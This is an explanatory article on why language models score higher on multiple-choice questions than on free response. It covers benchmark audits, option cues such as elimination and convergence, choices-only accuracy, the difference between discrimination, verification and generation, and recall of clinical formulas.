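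The responses show one way that options can lead a model to the correct answer despite a wrong calculation. On many questions where a model's program gave a badly wrong number, Ran and colleagues found that the model had computed the same number in its multiple-choice response, then picked the closest option. In some responses, the model stated that its computed value wasn't on the list.

For example, a stone dropped from 20 metres lands at about 19.8 metres per second. Suppose the options are 2.0, 14.0, 19.8 and 392, which come from the four formulas in the original multiple-choice question. A model that makes a mistake and gets 25 will pick 19.8 and receive full marks, even though its own answer is 26% too high, outside even the generous tolerance. If the options were 19.8, 22, 25 and 28, the same model would pick 25 and be marked wrong.

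Multiple choice gives models another advantage when a question has several parts. Each option lists a complete set of values, so a model that is sure of one value may be able to identify the whole set. When the model writes a program instead, the program has to get every value right. Ran and colleagues found cases where a model chose the correct letter but its program failed at least one part.

### The same models on better questions

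Ran and colleagues also built their own test, AtmosCoder-Bench, with 436 problems from 13 textbooks. They checked each answer against the textbook's where it printed one, and otherwise required three models from different developers to agree. An expert then worked through every problem. They removed formulas that the textbooks had supplied, so the models being tested had to find them. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 97.6% of the problems right.

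It would be misleading to set that figure beside the 49.6% in the table, because GPT-5.5 had its reasoning switched off there. These are the computed scores, within 5%, for matching configurations:

| Model | All 670 AtmosSci-Bench questions | 480 after the audit | 436 AtmosCoder-Bench problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 60.0 | 78.3 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 49.6 | 66.0 | 90.8 |
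| DeepSeek V4 Flash (no reasoning) | 43.3 | 57.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.3 | 25.4 | 41.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate falls from 40% to 4% across these columns, even though no model sees options in any of them. Many of its failures on the original questions therefore have little to do with the missing options. Some came from faulty answer keys. Others may have come from defects that the audit missed or from harder problems, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Ran and colleagues also selected their problems in a way that favours strong models. Where the textbook gave no answer, they included a problem only if three leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on one.

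Even so, the last column shows that the gap can't be large for a leading model of 2026 on carefully checked textbook calculations. Nobody has tested the models on AtmosCoder-Bench with options, but a model that gets 96% right without them could gain at most 4 points from having them. By comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 18 points from options on the audited multiple-choice questions.

### Medicine and news

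Scores also fell sharply in medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 four-option questions from three medical collections. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without, and every model lost at least 23 points. Another model graded the written answers, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its grades agreed with 49.

Many medical exam questions depend on their answer options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is" and leaves the rest to the options. Another asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing. The expected answer is CRISPR, but without the list a model could correctly name several other tools and presumably be marked wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no step for removing such questions. When the options were removed, accuracy fell most in MedMCQA, the source of both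 examples, by about 36 points, compared with about 29 points in the other two collections.

The models also wrote less when they had no options. The three largest drops in accuracy, of 37 to 40 points, belong to MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that the MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, rely more on the options than general models do. But all three models also used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question, with counts falling by a factor of about nine or more, compared with less than five for any other model. Qwen 3.5 9B, for example, went from about 5,700 tokens per multiple-choice question to about 530 per free-response question. These counts are only a rough guide, because they include the prompts and the multiple-choice figure covers an extra collection with longer prompts. Still, these models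 may have lost points because they reasoned less, and not only because the options were gone.

For questions about the day's news, the gap was about half as large. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on factual questions drawn from that day's BBC reports. On 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three models graded the answers. The weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost the least, at 11. The chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever model did the grading.

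Removing the options can change which model scores higher. On the atmospheric questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 8 points higher than GPT-5.5 with options but 6 points lower without them. Anyone who used the multiple-choice scores to choose between the two for calculations would have picked the worse one.

### When options don't help

In late 2024, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues tested five models on 300 school arithmetic problems and 300 simple deduction problems (*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, 2025). In their main comparison, each multiple-choice question had five options, the last always "Something else". Across 15 combinations of model and position of the correct option, the models were significantly more accurate on the arithmetic problems with short answers in eight and with multiple choice in two.

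Most of the losses came when the correct answer was the last option, "Something else". GPT-3.5 solved 79.6% of the arithmetic problems with no options and 83.7% when the correct number was always listed. Correcting for chance brings the second score down to 79.6%, so blind guessing would explain the whole gain. When "Something else" was always correct, GPT-3.5 scored 16.7%, although it reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems. Some models kept recalculating until they reached a number on the list.

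Song and colleagues also found a few cases where a model's calculation was slightly off but the options helped it choose the correct answer. These made up only about 1% of the faulty multiple-choice outputs from one model, Gemma 7B. The wrong options included numbers just 5% and 20% away from the correct answer, so a wrong result was less likely to be closest to the correct option.

### Why the gaps differ

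The table below compares the experiments. Scores are in percent and gaps in percentage points. The corrected gap adjusts for chance, assuming ten options for each formula question. For the atmospheric questions, the scores without options allow a 20% tolerance.

| Questions | Model | With options | Without | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | o3 | 69.1 | 57.2 | 11.9 | 8.5 |
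| Formulas | Qwen3-235B | 69.3 | 53.7 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Formulas | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | −0.5 |
| Atmospheric, all | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| Atmospheric, audited | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 79.8 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Atmospheric, audited | GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 85.8 | 69.0 | 16.8 | 12.1 |
| Atmospheric, audited | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| Medicine | Average of 12 | 82.3 | 50.9 | 31.3 | 25.4 |
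| Medicine | GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 20.5 |
| Medicine | MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 32.9 |
| News | Average of 6 | 86.9 | 70.2–71.1 | 15.8–16.7 | 12.5–13.4 |
| Arithmetic, key always listed | GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The corrected gap tends to be largest for models of middling ability. There is no gap for a model that can only guess, which is roughly the case for Llama 3.1 8B on the formula questions, or for one that can produce every answer without options. Models in between can sometimes rule out options, or get close to the right one, without being able to produce the answer. The pattern is loose, though, as DeepSeek V4 Flash gained more than twice as much from the options as GPT-5.5 on the same questions. None of these experiments includes a model released after July 2026, and stronger models should have smaller gaps wherever their free-response scores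 have risen towards 100%.

The effect of removing the options depends on the subject, because some questions specify the required answer more fully than others. A school arithmetic problem has a single number as its answer, so the options add little except a chance to guess. A medical question may leave unclear whether the answer should be a disease, its cause or the next test to order, and how specific it should be, until the options show this. Formula questions fall in between, because a clear question specifies the quantity but not always the variables that the answer should contain.

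Question quality may account for as much of the variation as either of these. Removing 28% of the atmospheric questions halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's corrected gap. Aggarwal and colleagues filtered their questions for missing context before removing the options, and their gaps are among the smaller ones, although the group theory question shows that such a filter doesn't catch everything. The medical questions had no comparable filter, so their 25-point gap after the chance correction probably overstates how much medical knowledge the models could recognise but not produce.

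## How a model can choose the right formula without being able to write it

Removing faulty questions from the atmospheric test halved the strongest model's gap between multiple-choice and free-response accuracy. Some of the remaining gap needs no special explanation, because a model can pick the right formula from a list every time and almost never write it, even when the question is sound.

### One set of probabilities, two scores

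A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could write. Suppose that, after reading a question, a model assigns 0.08 to the correct formula and 0.02 to each of the three wrong formulas that the tester uses as distractors. It assigns 0.12 to another wrong formula that isn't among the answer options. The remaining 0.74 is spread over many other answers, each with a probability below 0.12.

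If the model picks the most likely option on the list, it picks the correct formula, since 0.08 is more than 0.02. If it has to write the formula, the result depends on how its answer is chosen. Some testers have the model sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities, and it writes the correct formula 8% of the time. Others have it always give its most likely answer, so it never writes the correct formula, because the unlisted wrong one is more likely. On a test made up of such questions, this model would score 100% on multiple choice and either 8% or 0% in free response.

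The know-or-guess model would predict a multiple-choice score of only 0.08 + 0.92/4, or 31%. This is too low because it assumes that the language model guesses blindly whenever it can't reliably write the formula. Here the language model weakly prefers the correct formula to the three distractors, and the list leaves out every formula it would have ranked higher.

A model with a 0.08 probability of writing the correct formula on each attempt would still have about an 88% chance of writing it at least once in 25 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one is correct.

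Real models don't behave quite like this, because reading the options changes the probabilities. Testers can still apply the procedure literally by showing the model the question alone, calculating how likely it would be to continue with each option, and counting the most likely one as its choice. Chandak and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and compared the results with the problems the model solved in free response. They measured the match with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The procedure reached only 0.07, while ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26. So the example explains how a gap is possible, but raw probabilities are a poor guide to which problems a model can solve. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has no chance to reason before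 it answers.

### Choosing, checking and finding

Chandak and colleagues distinguish the tasks involved more formally:

- **Discrimination** is picking the correct answer from a list that is guaranteed to contain it.
- **Verification** is deciding whether a single proposed answer is correct.
- **Generation** is producing a correct answer from the question alone.

A perfect verifier can also discriminate, by testing the options one at a time. But a solver who discriminates well can't necessarily verify, because discrimination relies on the guarantee that one of the options is correct. If the list contained only √(gh) and 2gh, both wrong, a solver who is only good at picking the best option would still pick one of them.

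Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, though this depends on the question. If there is only one correct answer (counting equivalent forms as one), a perfect generator can also verify, by producing its own answer and comparing. But a solver that can only verify may have to try candidates until one passes, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, finding a function whose derivative is ln x takes integration by parts or a lucky guess. Checking the candidate x ln x − x takes one line, since its derivative is ln x + 1 − 1 = ln x. Many formulas in physics are solutions of differential equations, and a solver can check them in the same way.

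Checking an answer can also be harder than finding one when a question has many correct answers. Suppose someone asks for any speed that the dropped stone can't exceed. The answer 100√(gh) is obviously safe, but checking 1.42√(gh) requires knowing that the stone lands at about 1.414√(gh). Chandak and colleagues compare generating an answer to hitting a board with a dart, which gets easier as the board gets bigger, though tracing its edge may still be difficult.

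They also measured discrimination, verification and generation in Qwen models of various sizes, using MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. In the verification test, a model saw one option at a time and got credit for a question only if it accepted the correct answer and rejected every wrong one. Discrimination scores were much higher than verification and generation scores, which were close to each other, and the smaller models were worse at verification. Even the largest models, with 32 billion parameters, generated correct answers only about 60% of the time.

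Similar verification and generation scores do not show that checking a formula is as hard for a model as finding one. A model gets credit for verification only if all ten of its judgements on a question are right. If each judgement is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the model will get credit on only about 60% of the questions. Similar scores can also come from success on different questions. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% in verification and 52% in generation, but agreement between the two, measured by Scott's π, was only 0.43.

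Discrimination requires less than verification because the model only has to compare the options. If it thinks the key has a 40% chance of being right and each distractor has 10%, it will reject all four when it sees them separately, but it will still pick the key from the list. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tried a method between the two, in which four models scored each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others and the highest score was taken as the choice. This didn't consistently improve accuracy. On MMLU, a tie between options decided whether the answer counted as right on 4.9% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Seeing two formulas side by side makes it obvious where they differ, but the models couldn't make that comparison when they scored each option separately.

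### Using the options

Options can also give a solver information that the question doesn't. An option cue is any information in the options that helps the solver find the correct one without solving the problem.

**Elimination** is the most familiar method. The first section used units to rule out two of the four formulas for the dropped stone. Limiting cases work when the units are all correct. Suppose someone throws the stone downward at speed u, and the options for its landing speed are:

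- A. √(u² + 2gh)
- B. u + √(2gh)
- C. √(u² + gh)
- D. √(2gh) − u

If the height is zero, the stone has no time to speed up, so the answer must be u. That rules out D. If u is zero, the answer must be √(2gh), which rules out C. A and B pass both tests. To choose between them, the solver needs some physics, such as the fact that a stone that starts with some downward speed spends less time falling, so gravity adds less to its speed. B is wrong because it adds the full √(2gh) whatever the starting speed. A solver who can't tell A from B can still guess between them, with a 50% chance of being right instead of 25%.

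**Substituting the options back** means testing whether each one satisfies the conditions in the problem. The dropped stone must accelerate at g, and its acceleration is half the rate at which v² grows with the distance fallen, h. If v = √(2gh), then v² = 2gh, which grows at a rate of 2g, so the acceleration is g, as required. If v = √(gh), the acceleration is g/2, so that option is wrong. The solver has to know how speed and acceleration are related, but doesn't have to find the formula. Raman and colleagues observed this tactic, which they call "plug-and-chug", in an earlier test of economic reasoning.

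**Picking the nearest option** can turn a faulty calculation into a correct answer, as it did in the atmospheric problems. To see how often this happens, Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right with the options and wrong without them. Picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of these cases for reasoning models, but far more for some ordinary models, such as Gemma 3 12B, at 86%.

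Choosing the option nearest to a calculated answer only works when the error is small enough. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands reversibly at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. The nearest of the ten options is 3.2, which is also wrong.

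**Inferring the question from the options** sounds harder than it is. Smith (1998), in *Multiple-Choice Answers*, printed five items from an Ohio high school graduation test without their questions and invited readers to find the answers. One item had these options:

- A. $60.84
- B. $38.57
- C. $13.22
- D. $25.35

B minus C is D, and A divided by D is exactly 2.4. D is therefore related to all the other options, and it is the correct answer. The hidden question described a car repair bill of $92.56, with $31.72 for parts and the rest for 2.4 hours of labour, and asked for the hourly labour charge. Option A is the total labour cost, which a solver would get by stopping one step early. Options B and C come from dividing the wrong amount by 2.4. Distractors based on plausible mistakes are good at catching people who make those mistakes, but they also preserve parts of the calculation.

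Reasoning models also try to do this. For *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), one researcher read 180 chains of thought that models had written after seeing only the options. Some relied on shallow cues. In others, the models recalled relevant facts, compared properties of the options, pointed out inaccurate statements, or guessed the hidden question and answered it. None of the guessed questions exactly matched the original, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test during training.

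### The option most like the others

A more mechanical cue comes from the way people write distractors. Someone who has the correct formula can make a wrong one by changing a sign or leaving out a term. If they make each distractor with one such change, the correct formula will resemble every distractor more than the distractors resemble one another. A solver can then find it by picking the option with the most in common with the rest. Testing specialists call this convergence.

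The idea is usually traced to J. K. Smith, who described it in 1982 and later published the Ohio items. White and Zammarelli (1981), in *Convergence principles*, had already proposed three formal rules for deducing the correct answer from the set of options. They applied the rules to two intelligence tests and reported an experiment that supported the rules. NCCPA (2021), the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns its question writers that people can guess an answer if its terms are repeated most often across the options.

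WirelessMathBench contains a clear example. When a receiver has several antennas, each picks up its own copy of the signal. Maximum-ratio combining weights and aligns the copies so that they reinforce one another. The question asks which expression represents the resulting gain in the signal, the "coherent combining gain". Let L be the power that arrives by the direct path, T a term containing the trace of a covariance matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and Q the sum of some measures of how well the receiver has estimated the channel. The options are then:

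- A. (L + T)²
- B. (L + Q)²
- C. L + T + Q
- D. (L + T + Q)²

The key is D. Removing Q from it gives A, removing T gives B, and removing the square gives C. To get from one distractor to another always takes two changes, such as removing T and adding Q to turn A into B. The table counts the changes between each pair:

| Option | To A | To B | To C | To D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
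| B | 2 | – | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |

So anyone can find the key by counting, without knowing what an antenna is.

An even easier way to choose the formula is to check the options against the question's background text, which lists direct-path power, estimation quality and the covariance trace as the "key components". Only C and D contain all three. Choosing between them requires knowing only that the amplitudes of aligned signals add and that power is the square of amplitude.

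Li and colleagues published the answers of two models. DeepSeek-R1 chose D, explaining that D combines all three components and squares the sum, whereas B omits one and C lacks the square. OpenAI's o1 chose B, explaining that T normally belongs with interference or noise. Neither explanation derives the expression, and DeepSeek-R1's mostly compares the options with the list in the background. Its explanation doesn't show which cues it used, since a model's explanation may differ from the process that produced its answer.

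It's hard to see how either model could have written D from the background text. The full formula is T = pK tr(Θ), where tr(Θ) is the trace. The text mentions the trace but not p or K, so a solver wouldn't know to multiply by them. The multiple-choice options supply p and K, as well as the chance to recognise the formula.

The stone question in the first section has the same weakness. Its options were 2gh, √(2gh), √(gh) and √(2h/g). Each distractor differs from the key by one change (dropping the root, dropping the 2, or dividing by g instead of multiplying) and from the other distractors by two. Better options would be √(2gh), √(gh), 2gh and gh, which cover every combination of keeping or dropping the root and the 2. Each is one change away from two of the others and two changes away from the third, so counting changes doesn't reveal the key. A solver can still eliminate the two without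 a root by checking units.

Convergence doesn't always work. Another of Smith's Ohio items has the options 2 5/8, 3 3/8, 3 7/8 and 2 7/8 inches. The fraction 7/8 appears twice and the other fractions once, while 2 and 3 appear twice each, so convergence points to 3 7/8 or 2 7/8, but the key is 2 5/8. It is unknown how many of the 125 multiple-choice questions in WirelessMathBench follow the pattern of the combining-gain question. Li and colleagues had experts check that the distractors were plausible and incorrect, but distractors that pass that check can still reveal the correct answer.

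### Answering without the question

Chandak and colleagues hid the questions to measure how much the options alone reveal. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from only the options, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen in training. Its score is called the choices-only accuracy. The last column of the table shows this score after the chance correction. All figures are percentages.

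| Test | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of its additional distractors, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by models make the key easier to spot. In one biology question from MMLU-Pro, the key is far longer than any other option. In the entropy question, the key is 0, with no unit, while every other option ends in "J/K".

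Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that could use a cue doesn't necessarily do so when it also sees the question. It may answer the biology question from what it learned about biology, without using the length of the options. These results therefore don't mean that 41% of a model's correct answers on MMLU-Pro come from cues. When prompted without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% from the options, so it had to learn many of the cues from examples. However, the 41% comes from one small model, and a better one might get more right from the options alone.

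Raman and colleagues also hid the questions, but they let models reason about the options without training them to do so. Every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning one, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. After adjusting for the number of options, MMLU-Pro was harder than MMLU for nearly all the non-reasoning models to exploit. Chandak and colleagues found the opposite, probably because a model trained on thousands of option lists can learn how GPT-4 Turbo's distractors differ from the original ones, whereas a model that sees a single list has nothing to compare it with.

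The formula questions in the previous section came from the mathematics and engineering parts of SuperGPQA, so the SuperGPQA results matter for them. Across the whole collection, the options clearly contain clues to the correct answer, but formulas offer fewer stylistic cues than sentences do, and Chandak and colleagues don't give a separate score for formulas.

### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

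Hiding the question also removes the cues that depend on it. Units, for example, don't help a solver who doesn't know whether to look for a speed or a time. To include these cues, Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 collections of questions, in several arrangements. In one, the model saw the question and options together before reasoning. In another, it reasoned about the question alone and gave a free response. In a third, it reasoned about the question before seeing the options, then had to choose one. For some tests, they also replaced one option with a version of "none of the above", worded "No other option is correct".

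Their measure of exploitation, which the first section introduced, is closely related to the corrected gap in the second set of experiments. Let A be the accuracy with k options and F the accuracy in free response. The exploitation score is

E = (A − 1/k) − F(k − 1)/k

In the same symbols, the corrected gap is

G = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k) − F

Since 1 − 1/k is the same as (k − 1)/k, multiplying G by (k − 1)/k gives

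G(k − 1)/k = (A − 1/k) − F(k − 1)/k = E

E is three quarters of G with four options and nine tenths of G with ten. In the first section's example, E was 17.5 points, so G is 23.3. Both describe the same result, but E is in points of the multiple-choice score, while G is in points of the ability that the correction estimates. The same G therefore gives a higher E on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, only because MMLU-Pro has more options.

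Nearly every model had a positive E. Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them, and that the difference was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.34% in free response and could gain at most 23 points. The reasoning models with the highest E were mostly small. Nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those with the lowest free-response scores had the largest gaps.

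Some of this comes from the grading. The software that compared numbers rounded the stored answer to as many decimal places as the model gave, and marked the response wrong if the two numbers still differed. If the stored answer was 19.8 and a model wrote the more accurate 19.799, the model lost the mark. Raman and colleagues intended to penalise excessive precision, but the rule also lowers free-response scores and so raises E.

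The order of reasoning and options matters more for their main conclusion. They found that multiple choice was a good proxy for free-response performance as long as a model did all its reasoning before it saw the options. Models that could reason after seeing the options gained more from them. To estimate how much of this gain also required the question, they subtracted what each model could get from the options alone. They could do this for the non-reasoning models and for the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning could be switched off before the options were shown. All but one of these models still showed a gain after the subtraction.

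Hanna and Feng found a similar but smaller effect. They tested models that could see the options while reasoning, then tested them without the options and had a model match each answer to an option. On MMLU, seeing the options added 3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some MMLU questions make little sense without their options, so these differences don't come entirely from cues.

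Adding the option "No other option is correct" tests whether a model can reject a whole list. In one question out of k, this option replaced the correct answer and so became the right choice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs chose it on 58% of those questions, and on only about 6% of the questions where the correct answer was still listed. Ranking the options always puts one first, even if they are all wrong, so a model needs some ability to verify answers to detect that the correct one is missing.

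When the question was hidden, reasoning models chose "No other option is correct" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their chains of thought suggest that they often treated the task as a trick question. Adding this option also cut their lead over the non-reasoning models by more than half, which means that much of the lead had depended on the correct answer being listed.

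More recent work suggests that the strongest models don't rely much on weak distractors. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one list, and the model had to match each question to its answer. If a model had relied on eliminating a question's own weak distractors, the extra options should lower its score. On QuALITY, a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell 24 points, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only 3. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell 1 point and Gemma 4 26B's fell 21.

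Eltahir and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly recognise their answers and that weaker ones get more of their score by elimination. They ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a model could do by reasoning through the options at length. Pooling also leaves the correct answer on the list, so a model could recognise √(2gh) among twenty formulas but be unable to write it without them. For formulas, pooling might not make elimination much harder, since the answer to a question about the time of the fall has the wrong units for a question about speed.

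### Is elimination part of knowing the subject?

Some of what Raman and colleagues call exploitation is partial knowledge of the subject, such as knowing the units of acceleration. One could argue that multiple-choice questions should reward this knowledge, and that the corrected gap wrongly counts it as a defect.

The objection is easier to judge by comparing how much the same knowledge helps with and without a list of options. For the dropped stone, units determine the formula except for the number in front of √(gh). Knowing this much gets no marks in free response, but gives a 50% chance of full marks with the list. For the stone thrown at speed u, units leave much more undecided. The ratio u²/(gh) has no units, so the speed could be √(gh) multiplied by any function of that ratio. The correct function is √(2 + u²/(gh)), which can't be found by checking units. But if two of the four options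 had the wrong units, checking units would still give a 50% chance of choosing the right formula.

In general, the more variables a formula has, the less of it units can determine. In multiple choice, how much units help depends on the distractors. If a careless question writer gives every distractor the wrong units, checking units is enough to find the answer. So elimination shows some knowledge of the subject, but the marks it earns are a poor measure of how much.

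The objection also doesn't cover every cue. A test-taker can notice that one option lacks a unit without knowing any thermodynamics, or count the changes between options without knowing any wireless engineering. Inferring the hidden question falls somewhere in between. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* treats it as a respectable skill that may even go beyond what the original question was testing. Smith suggested that many multiple-choice tests of people's knowledge are really tests of general intelligence. In both cases, the test measures a real skill other than the one it is supposed to measure.

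Raman and colleagues' score adds all of these together. A high E could come from a model that knows a lot of physics but can't finish a derivation, or from one that is good at spotting careless distractors. To tell them apart, a tester would have to give both models questions whose distractors all have the right units and limiting cases and don't converge on the key. The first model would lose some of its advantage because its partial knowledge would rule out fewer options, but it should lose less than the second.

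### Writing the answer but not choosing it

Models also sometimes fail to choose a correct answer that they can write, even when the question has only one correct answer and they could write it first and then look for it on the list.

Peter West, Ximing Lu and colleagues gave an early version of the idea in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). They proposed that a model's ability to generate text or images may not depend on a comparable ability to understand them, as it seems to in people. Their experiments, which used models from 2023, supported this overall, although the results varied with the task and between text and images. Because the paradox compares models with people, it doesn't imply a negative format gap. A model could be better than people at producing answers and worse than people at choosing them, yet still choose more accurately than it writes.

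In later measurements by Chandak and colleagues, the Qwen models were much better at choosing answers than at writing them on both MMLU-Pro and MATH, so the results don't show a general reversal. The smaller models came closest to the paradox, because they had more trouble judging answers one at a time than expected from their generation scores.

Models often write a correct answer and then pick the wrong letter once they see the options, though. Raman and colleagues report figures for this from 0.8% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, but don't make clear what these are percentages of. They gave the models credit if either response was correct, and attribute such cases to trouble with mapping an answer to a letter. That explanation is plausible, because Qwen2.5-32B is the stronger of the two models and should recognise its own answer more often.

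The position of an option can also affect the choice. Hanna and Feng rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 55% of the MMLU questions, and GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20%. Letting Llama reason first raised its accuracy by 6 points, but it still changed its answer on 53% of the questions. On each of those questions, at least one of its choices must have been wrong, whether or not it could have written the right answer.

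In other cases, the model has less opportunity to reason when it chooses. GPT-4.1 mini got 81.8% of the MMLU questions right when it replied directly with a letter, and 89.1% when it could reason with the options in view. When it reasoned without seeing the options, and a model then matched its answer to one of them, it scored 85.8%. Comparing only the first and last of these scores would make it look as if GPT-4.1 mini could produce answers that it couldn't recognise.

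## Where written formulas and derivations go wrong

Without a list of options, a model has to recall a relevant formula, adapt it to the conditions in the question, complete the algebra and check the result. The table shows what each stage involves for the falling stone and how a list would have helped.

| Stage | For the stone | What a list of options would add |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Speed is gt and distance is gt²/2 | The finished formula, among wrong ones |
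| Fit | The stone starts from rest, g is constant, air makes no difference | The variables in the answer, which hint at the intended assumptions |
| Algebra | Solve for t and substitute | A target to aim for, or to test by substitution |
| Check | Test units and limiting cases | A warning if the result isn't listed |

Solvers don't always follow this order, since they may start over after a failed check. But separating the stages makes it easier to see what went wrong, especially when researchers supply the formula and leave the rest to the model.

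### Recalling the formula

Clinical formulas provide a fairly direct test of recall, because many contain coefficients that nobody could derive from first principles. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models on 1,100 cases, each of which required the result of one of 55 clinical calculators. The models wrote short programs for a computer to run, so they didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves.

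The 7-billion-parameter model got 75.31% right and the 32-billion-parameter model got 90.53% when given the formula and the patient's values. When the models had to recall the formula and find the values in the patient's notes, their scores fell to 28.04% and 44.71%, drops of 47.27 and 45.82 points. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues point out that these drops reflect both failures to recall the formula and failures to extract the right values.

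Other results from the same study suggest that recall was the bigger problem. The researchers had working hand-written programs for 22 of the calculators, which cover 440 cases. These are the percentages correct on those cases:

| Formula | Patient's values | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hand-written program | Found by the model | 97.09 | 97.50 |
| Supplied as text | Supplied | 84.18 | 98.64 |
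| Recalled by the model | Found by the model | 39.59 | 57.55 |

Having to find the values lowered scores by only about 3 points when a hand-written program did the rest, and the larger model lost little by writing its own program from a supplied formula. Neither loss is nearly large enough to explain the larger model's 41-point drop when it also had to recall the formula. These comparisons don't perfectly separate finding values from knowing the formula, since a hand-written program presumably determines which values the model should look for, but knowing which values a formula needs is part of knowing the formula.

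In another comparison, both models received the patient's values and did the arithmetic themselves. Adding the formula raised the smaller model's score from 29.20% to 72.02% and the larger model's from 49.82% to 83.47%. The models also received more of the notes when they had the formula, but in a separate test a longer excerpt added only 4 to 12 points.

Some failures came from using a close variant of the right formula. The anion gap, for example, is the difference between certain positive and negative ions in the blood. Some versions include potassium and others don't, and one error in the study was including potassium in a corrected anion gap. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also found that current guidelines had replaced four of the 55 calculators, although the test still counts the old versions as correct. Recalling a formula in this test therefore includes guessing which version the tester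 wants, which a list of options would often make clear.

### Facts that models store but don't produce

A model that can't write a formula may still have it stored internally. Researchers have studied this mostly with simple facts, such as who wrote a book. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about such facts and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in any of its 1,000 attempts.

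The correct formula in the previous section's example had a probability of 8%, so a model would almost certainly write it within 1,000 attempts. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts probably has a probability below 0.3%. Repeated sampling won't help much with such an answer, even if someone can pick out the right one. However, a classifier trained on other questions did the ranking here, so the result doesn't show that the model itself would choose correctly from a list.

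Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied larger models using only the models' written output. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall 25% to 33%. The definitions account for some of this difference, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answered all four differently worded questions correctly.

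Two of those four questions reversed the direction of the fact. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question asks which band played its first gig there. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they picked it from a list. So, at least for facts, a model may recognise an answer equally well in both directions but have trouble producing it in one.

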